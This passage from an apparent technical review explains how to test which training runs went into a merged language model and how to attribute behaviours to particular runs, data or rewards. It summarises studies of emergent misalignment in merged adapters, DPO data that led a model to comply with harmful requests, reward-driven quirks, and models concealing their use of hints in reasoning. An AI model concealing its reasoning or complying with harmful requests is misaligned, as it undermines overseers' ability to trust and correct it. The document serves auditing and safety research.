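Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on three models with known origins. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, merges two models using SLERP, with coefficients that vary by layer and follow opposite patterns for attention and feed-forward weights. The tool recovered both patterns, with a correlation of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. Its largest feed-forward error was in the first layer, where the two source models were almost identical, so no method could determine how much each contributed.

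For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with DARE and TIES, the published coefficients are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it did not classify the model as a merge, because the mixture's residual was only 22% lower than the best single candidate's, and the threshold is 30%. The threshold is that high because an unrelated sibling can reduce the residual by about 25% by chance. DARE makes the test harder by adding noise. The recipe kept 60% of the entries in each update, which gives a random error about 0.8 times the size of each original change. Two of the three updates also had a correlation of 0.987, which made their shares hard to separate.

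The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B. The tool gave Monarch-7B a coefficient of 1.000 when it was among the candidates, but when it was left out, the tool gave 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents, the same distortion as in the toy example.

These results are promising, but the test covered only three models, and the two developers published it without institutional backing. The candidates were also public fine-tunes whose updates may be much larger than those of typical GRPO runs.

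Rounding could bias the coefficient estimates when updates are small, because it erases many of the changes that only one run made. For an average of four GRPO runs, least squares may give coefficients below 0.25 even if the developer honestly reported 0.25 for each run. Repeating the claimed merge with the same rounding avoids this problem, which is another reason to record the precision.

### Provenance tests and their accuracy on merges

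Most published provenance tests check only whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights. The method matches each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether matching units occupy the same positions, as they usually do in related models.

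The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama-7B architecture. It worked even for a model with 750 billion tokens of further training. A second version can detect related models after someone has reordered the units to hide the connection.

This test couldn't show which runs a company averaged if they all started from one anchor, though, because the released model is related to every run from that anchor, including the rejected ones. It could still disprove a claim that the company trained its model from scratch.

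Horwitz and colleagues try to reconstruct a whole family tree of models. Their method links models with similar weights and uses the number of extreme weight values to decide which came first. On image models, it recovered 94% to 100% of the links when every model had the same kind of fine-tuning. For mixed kinds, they report 83% in one part of the paper and 90% in another. The method also correctly placed four of the five public versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

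A family tree gives each model one parent, so it can't represent a merge, which has several. Distances between models can also be misleading. Suppose three runs each end at distance r from the anchor, and their updates are perpendicular. Their average lies 0.58r from the anchor and 0.82r from each run. Based on distance alone, the average looks like the anchor's child and the runs look like the average's children, even though the average was made from the runs. Counting extreme values might not correct this, since the average may fall between the anchor and the runs on that measure too.

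In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of three image models, fine-tuned each average five times, and identified both parents of every merged model. But the three parents came from separate pretraining runs, so their weights were almost unrelated. Sibling runs from one anchor are much harder to tell apart. The similarity scores are also a poor guide to the merge coefficients. One equal-weight average had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with its first parent and 0.192 with its second, apparently because the first parent's weights were about five times as large.

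The scanner in *modelDNA* found the right ancestor for all 13 models in its main benchmark, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It labelled AlphaMonarch-7B, the only model there with a merge in its ancestry, as an unresolved member of the Mistral family. The scanner reports a possible merge only when a model matches two different families, so it would not flag an average of DPO or GRPO runs from one anchor. The user has to suspect a merge and supply the candidates.

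Outsiders often can't see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that instead compares the first token that two models produce on many random prompts. If a suspect model agrees with a possible parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models, the test reports a relationship. In experiments with more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported relationships were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true ones.

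When there are several possible parents, this test requires the best match to beat every other candidate significantly. Two ingredients with equal coefficients might agree with the merged model equally often, and then neither would pass. The best match could also be the anchor, since averaging moves a model closer to it.

Other tests need different kinds of access. *Stemma* (2026) needs token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact statistical tests based on the order of the training data. A developer who keeps a record of that order can later test whether someone else's model descends from theirs.

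Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, so the only evidence of a distilled ingredient's teachers may be the developer's records or similarities between the ingredient's answers and the teachers'.

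## Tracing a behaviour back to the runs behind it

Provenance tests can identify the runs that went into a merge, but not which of them makes the model behave in a particular way. Attribution assigns a behaviour, in whole or part, to particular runs or data. For example, a developer whose released model recommends unsafe drug doses needs attribution to find out which run to fix. For a merged model, this means asking how much the behaviour would have changed if the developer had left out or altered one run.

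Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage in this way. They take the final model's score on some measure of behaviour and subtract the score it would have had if training had skipped that stage. If f(θ) is the behaviour score of a model with weights θ, the corresponding effect of run i on a merge is

f(merge) − f(merge without run i).

The score could be the percentage of test prompts that trigger the behaviour, for example, or the average length of an answer.

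### Two ways to leave out a run

"Without run i" can mean that the developer sets the run's update to zero and keeps the other coefficients unchanged, or that they reweight the remaining runs so that the coefficients add up to the original total.

Suppose each of three runs, at full strength, makes answers 60 words longer, and the effects add up in proportion to the coefficients. The plain average's answers are then 60 words longer than the anchor's. Setting one run's update to zero leaves two runs with coefficients of one third, which add 40 words, so the missing run's measured effect is 20 words. If the two remaining runs are instead reweighted to one half each, they still add 60 words, so the missing run's measured effect is zero.

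Zeroing measures what an update does in the released weights, while reweighting measures how the model would differ if the developer had left that run out of the average. If the developer would then have searched for new coefficients, estimating that difference also requires repeating the search. Readers can't make much of an attribution claim without knowing which of these methods produced it.

To leave a run out of a TIES merge, the developer has to repeat the whole merge, because subtracting that run's term isn't enough. In the earlier toy example, τ_2 raised the first weight by 0.6, and TIES gave that weight a merged change of 0.7. Leaving out τ_2 increases the change to 0.8, because only the larger update from τ_1 is left to average.

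### When the effects add up

For small updates, a second-order expansion around the anchor separates what each run does by itself from what the runs do together:

f(θ0 + Σ λ_i τ_i) ≈ f(θ0) + Σ λ_i g·τ_i + ½ Σ λ_i² τ_i·Hτ_i + Σ_(i<j) λ_i λ_j τ_i·Hτ_j.

Here g is the gradient of f at the anchor, and H is the matrix of f's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum has a first-order term for each run, the next corrects each of those terms for curvature, and the last has a cross term for each pair of runs.

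Leaving out a run removes its own terms and every cross term that involves it. The leave-one-out effects of all the runs therefore sum to the total change plus the cross terms, because each cross term is counted twice. If the cross terms are negligible, adding a run to the anchor and removing it from the full merge give the same estimate of its effect, so its credit is unambiguous. Otherwise, the developer needs a rule for dividing the cross terms between runs.

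Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give an exact version for two updates u and v, which doesn't require them to be small:

interaction = f(θ0 + u + v) − f(θ0 + u) − f(θ0 + v) + f(θ0).

A developer can compute this from four test scores, without any derivatives.

Perpendicular updates can interact, and Ji and colleagues show that this is true however small the updates are. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both zero at the anchor, and f = xy. An update of (0.1, 0) leaves f at zero, as does (0, 0.1), but together they raise it to 0.01. *DisTaC* (2025) expands the loss for two merged updates and finds that the cross term can have either sign. The GRPO updates described earlier are nearly perpendicular, but that does not guarantee that the effects of the runs add up.

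Small coefficients help because halving all of them halves the first-order terms but quarters the cross terms. Averaging more runs also shrinks the coefficients, but it helps less than this suggests because it adds more cross terms. In a plain average of K runs, each cross term scales as 1/K², but each run has K − 1 of them. Their total therefore stays about as large relative to the run's first-order term, which scales as 1/K, unless the cross terms have mixed signs and partly cancel.

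A developer can also estimate these terms by testing merges with different coefficients. *MAP* (2024) maps the trade-off between two tasks by fitting a quadratic to the scores of about 20 merges of two models, and the same fit would provide the cross term. A full quadratic has 6 unknowns for two runs, 21 for five and 66 for ten, so the number of merges needed grows faster than the number of runs.

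### An example with three runs

Suppose a developer merges runs A, B and C and finds an unwanted behaviour in 22% of answers. The developer tests every combination, setting missing updates to zero:

| Runs in the merge | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (the anchor) | 10% |
| A, or A and C | 14% |
| B, C, or B and C | 10% |
| A and B, or all three | 22% |

The merge raised the rate by 12 points. A adds 4 points by itself and B adds none, so the other 8 points come from their interaction (22 − 14 − 10 + 10). This could happen if A makes the model more willing to give medical advice and B makes it state exact figures. C makes no difference in any combination.

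Leaving out A lowers the rate from 22% to 10%, an effect of 12 points. Leaving out B lowers it to 14%, an effect of 8. The two effects sum to 20 because both include the 8-point interaction.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the rise among the runs so that the shares sum to the total. Each run's share is how much the rate changes when that run is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the runs to the anchor one at a time. A adds 4 points in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 12 in the other half, for an average of 8. B adds nothing when it comes before A and 8 points when it comes after, for an average of 4.

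| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one run to the anchor | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave one run out of the merge | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The developer needs the leave-one-out effects to decide what to fix, because they predict what happens if a run is removed. Removing run A lowers the rate by 12 points, although its Shapley value is 8. Shapley values are more useful for dividing responsibility, for instance between two teams or data suppliers.

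The division also depends on the scale. If the developer measures the behaviour in log-odds instead of percentage points, A's share rises from 67% to 71%. But no change of scale can remove the interaction, because B affects a model that includes A but has no effect on the anchor.

Leave-one-out can also miss a cause. Suppose two runs trained against the same faulty reward model, and including either one or both raises the rate from 10% to 22%. Removing just one leaves the rate at 22%, so each run has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although its Shapley value is 6 points. A developer who averages many similar runs should therefore also try leaving out whole groups, such as all the runs that share a reward model or dataset.

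### Interactions in real merges

The scores in *To Mix or To Merge* give a rough idea of how strongly GRPO runs interact. The table shows how many points a TIES merge of two specialists gains over the SFT model, compared with the sum of the two specialists' separate gains.

| Benchmark | Runs | Separate gains | Sum | Gain of the merge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool use) | Agentic, coding | 9.1, 0.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 | +2.5 |
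| IFEval | Instruction following, coding | 11.5, −0.7 | 10.7 | 14.4 | +3.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics, coding | 21.6, 5.6 | 27.2 | 24.3 | −2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Coding, agentic | 9.1, 7.0 | 16.1 | 10.6 | −5.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Coding, mathematics | 9.1, 3.7 | 12.8 | 4.5 | −8.3 |

Some of the differences are nearly as large as the gains. They reflect more than interactions between the runs, because TIES drops and averages changes instead of adding the two updates. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. A cleaner test would use task arithmetic and score each run at the coefficient it has in the merge, with the other run's coefficient set to zero.

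Zhou and Rodolà give a cleaner example, using models that name a hidden word. They split the update of a jointly trained model into the best combination of two single-task updates and a remainder. With only the combination applied, the model named the word 9.7% of the time. With only the remainder it never did, and with both it did so 23.7% of the time. The interaction between the two parts therefore accounts for 14 points, more than either part achieved alone.

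Their misaligned adapters, described earlier, illustrate how much the result can depend on the way a run is removed. An equal mixture of two misaligned adapters stayed broadly misaligned, but the misalignment almost disappeared when one was paired with a harmless adapter instead. Setting either misaligned adapter to zero would therefore probably remove nearly all the misalignment, so each would look fully responsible. If the other adapter were then reweighted to full strength, the misalignment would be roughly unchanged and neither would look responsible. This prediction still needs a direct test, because a harmless adapter is not quite the same as a zero update.

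### The procedure

A developer who has kept the ingredients can trace a behaviour in four steps:

1. Test the anchor, every ingredient and the merge on the same prompts.
2. Remerge without each run in turn, and test the results.
3. Vary the coefficient of the suspected run while keeping the others fixed.
4. Look for the cause in that run's data and rewards.

Testing each ingredient run often identifies a suspect run immediately, since merges seem to inherit most of their skills from their specialists. But it can miss an interaction between runs. In the example above, run B passes the test because its rate equals the anchor's.

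Good results from the ingredients can be equally misleading. Ji and colleagues made thousands of random changes to the weights of language models and kept those that improved performance on a task. For five models of at least 1.5 billion parameters, they averaged the best candidate for one task with the best for another. Only 26.9% of these merges did better than the original model on both tasks, and 57.9% did worse on at least one. However, the effects were small, and random changes may combine differently from trained updates.

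After the second step, the developer should compare the sum of the leave-one-out effects with the total change. If they differ, such as 20 against 12, the runs interact, and testing pairs of runs can then locate the interaction. A match is weaker evidence that the runs don't interact, because positive and negative cross terms can cancel. Some behaviours might also appear only when three runs are combined. Ji and colleagues note that a larger merge isn't necessarily compatible even if each pair is.

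These comparisons need many prompts. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the difference between rates of 22% and 14%, and about 2.2 points for the interaction, which combines four rates. With 100 prompts per model, the standard errors rise to 5.4 and 6.9 points, so the 8-point interaction could easily be chance. Giving every model the same prompts usually reduces the error somewhat.

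Varying a run's coefficient tests whether the behaviour strengthens and weakens with it, but extrapolating from a small change is risky. In Zhou and Rodolà's medical adapter for Qwen, lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.9 removed 22% of the broad misalignment. At that rate, removing the adapter would eliminate an impossible 220% of it. Misalignment actually fell steeply to 10% at a coefficient of 0.6 and then flattened.

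### Remerging instead of retraining

Computing Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the runs, which means 32 models for five runs and 1,024 for ten. Sampling random orderings of the runs reduces the work and gives an estimate whose error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

This is practical for merges because no subset needs a new training run. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training on all five domains took 10,051 GPU hours. If GPU hours are proportional to the amount of data, joint training on every subset would take about 161,000, since each domain appears in 16 of the 32 subsets. Remerging the specialists takes minutes per subset, plus testing time. If each test takes one GPU hour, the whole analysis takes about 32 GPU hours.

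The developer needs to retrain only to test a change within a run, such as removing a dataset. They then repeat that run and merge again. For these specialists, this would take from 1,141 GPU hours for science to 6,404 for coding.

Researchers have applied Shapley values to merged models, though not to merges of DPO or GRPO runs. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024) used them to value each model in a speech-recognition merge, because a model's own test score is a poor guide to its contribution. In *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, Alipour and Amiri (2026) used merges to estimate the value of datasets. They fine-tuned one model on each dataset, merged the models in every combination, and compared the resulting Shapley values with those from joint training on every combination of datasets. The two methods ranked about 87% of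 dataset pairs in the same order for nine text datasets and a small language model, and about 88% for ten image datasets.

Remerging only approximates the answer in that study, because the question is about joint training. For a released merge, remerging without one run gives the exact effect of removing it, apart from testing errors, as long as the other runs stay the same.

Alipour and Amiri's formulas also contain both definitions of removal. Their main method gives every update a fixed coefficient, while a simplified version of their privacy protocol divides by the number of models in the subset. The choice can change the sign of a run's Shapley value. Suppose three runs make answers 90, 60 and 30 words longer at full strength. With fixed coefficients of one third, their Shapley values are 30, 20 and 10 words. If each subset is a plain average, the values are 42.5, 20 and −2.5. The last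 run's value is negative because adding it to the other runs lowers their average.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) is closer to DPO. It uses models trained on one dataset each to reconstruct the scores that a model trained on each combination of datasets would give to complete answers. It combines the models' scores rather than their weights, so the values it assigns to datasets don't apply directly to a merged checkpoint.

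### Inside the responsible run

Once the developer has found the run, the cause may be a small part of its data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data, to particular preference pairs. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It refused the same requests without the instruction, and the SFT checkpoint almost always refused both versions.

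The researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and, for each prompt, ran a harmful answer and a harmless answer through the SFT model. They subtracted the average internal activations for the harmless answer from those for the harmful one, then averaged the results over the prompts to get a single direction. They computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 DPO pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In many of the top pairs, the prompt was a harmful request and the label favoured compliance over refusal.

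To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed them or swapped their labels, then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint:

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap random pairs | 5.0% |
| Swap top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

Retraining makes this much stronger evidence than the ranking alone. But swapping random pairs also helped, so part of the improvement from swapping doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. The smaller differences may be random variation between training runs, which the published confidence intervals don't cover. For example, removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.2%, while removing 30,000 lowered it.

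Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method. But when only 3,000 pairs were removed, the gradient-based method found more of the harmful data, with 3.8% harmful responses against 5.1% for the faster method.

These experiments used single DPO runs. The method could extend to a merge, because all the activations come from the starting checkpoint, which several DPO runs can share. A developer could compare the merged model's answers with the anchor's and rank the preference pairs from every run together. Nobody has shown that this works for a merge, and Xiao and Aranguri leave its use for SFT and reinforcement learning open.

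The cause may also be a reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave unusually high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other modes. The reward did not target those other modes, but a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them.

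### Influence without a coefficient

A run can influence a model through the data it generates, even if none of its weights are in the merge. Feedback loops like this, as in Llama 3's six rounds of training, make it harder to trace a behaviour back to specific runs.

Suppose the behaviour in the A, B, C example had a rate of 4% before an earlier run's answers became SFT data, and training on this data raised the anchor's rate to 10%. The earlier run then accounts for 6 of the final 22 percentage points. Setting A, B and C to zero only returns the rate to 10%, and the earlier run has no update in the merge to remove. Measuring its full effect would require making new SFT data without its answers, then training a new anchor and new versions of A, B and C.

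Outside models can have the same kind of influence through training data, without contributing any weights. The preferred and rejected answers in OLMo 2's DPO data came from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them. Xiao and Aranguri found that a few of these models supplied a disproportionate share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing all the data from four of them lowered the harmful response rate to between 1.2% and 2.3%, depending on which activation-based ranking was used to choose the four. The results table doesn't include a comparison with four models removed at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using less data.

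Rejected runs can also affect the released model, even though their coefficients are zero. For example, a developer might reject a chat run because its answers are too long, then add a length penalty to the replacement. Rejected merges have an effect as well, because their scores influence the final coefficients. A lineage record can preserve these decisions, but measuring their effect requires repeating them.

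Training after a merge also makes it harder to trace a behaviour to one run. LongCat-Flash-Thinking had a stage of PPO after its specialist models were merged, so remerging without one of them only gives a new starting point for that stage. To learn how the final model would change, the developer would have to repeat the PPO or estimate its effect.

### Tracing behaviour to stages of training

Zhang and colleagues have a method for estimating, without retraining, how skipping a stage would affect the final model. It takes the change that each training step made to the weights and uses the second derivatives of the loss to estimate how later steps would have amplified or reduced that change. Adding up the results for all the steps in a stage gives the stage's estimated effect.

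The estimates of each stage's effect were tested by retraining without that stage. They correlated with the real effects at 0.86 to 0.98 across three stages for a fine-tuned Gemma-3 model that classified toxic comments, and at 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces. The error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage, so late stages are usually easier to attribute. Planted bad examples were harder to locate when they were spread evenly across the training batches, a problem similar to that of a fault shared by every run in a merge.

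All of these stages came one after another, without a merge. A merge is simpler in one respect, since a run's contribution to the merged weights is exactly λ_i τ_i and needs no estimate. The method could be more useful for training after a merge, but it needs a detailed record of every step and a lot of computation for large models. It also keeps the later training data fixed. In GRPO, the model would have sampled different answers if an earlier stage had been missing, so the estimate would leave out that part of the effect.

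Comparing public checkpoints from successive training stages takes fewer resources. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested four checkpoints of OLMo 3 on questions that contained a hint, and checked whether the model followed the hint and whether it concealed this in its reasoning. Concealment was lowest after SFT. It rose after DPO, even though the model followed hints less often, and did not return to its SFT level after reinforcement learning.

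*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used the same model family but measured how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. By this measure, explanations generally improved through post-training, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model did best after its final reinforcement learning. Both results can hold because explanations can become more informative overall while more often leaving out the model's use of a hint. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a training stage appears to improve or worsen faithfulness.

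*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3, another open model, had learned from its SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some quirks and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them. If the same holds for the DPO or GRPO runs in a merge, a quirk from SFT will be in the anchor and every ingredient, so leaving out any one run is unlikely to remove it.

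Comparing successive checkpoints measures each stage's effect in only one order, like adding A, then B, then C. In the example above, B adds 8 points in that order but none when added first. The rise in concealment after DPO is therefore the effect of DPO on that SFT model, and might be different after other SFT data. If a stage's checkpoint is an average of several runs, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

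### Comparing internal representations

Some behaviours are so rare or unexpected that developers have no test for them. Model diffing instead looks for differences between two models' internal representations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes how earlier studies used it to examine emergent misalignment and models with hidden behaviours, and extends it to models with different architectures.

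The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to legal language or to requests for medical advice. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models at once, so researchers can look for features that only one of them has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning. In tests that included emergent misalignment, its method performed about as well as one in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the model, and it required much less analysis.

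*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead retrains the dictionary for each successive checkpoint while keeping the features in the same positions. This makes it easier to see changes in individual features that a shared dictionary can average away. The method requires every checkpoint to have the same architecture and vocabulary, as the anchor, ingredients and result of a merge already do.

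These studies compare fine-tuned models with their base models, successive training stages with each other, or models with unrelated architectures. Using their methods to trace a merged model's behaviour to the models averaged into it would be a new application. A developer could look for features that changed in the merged model and check which of the original models have the same change. A match would suggest which run to investigate, but the developer would still need to remerge without that run to find out whether it causes the behaviour.
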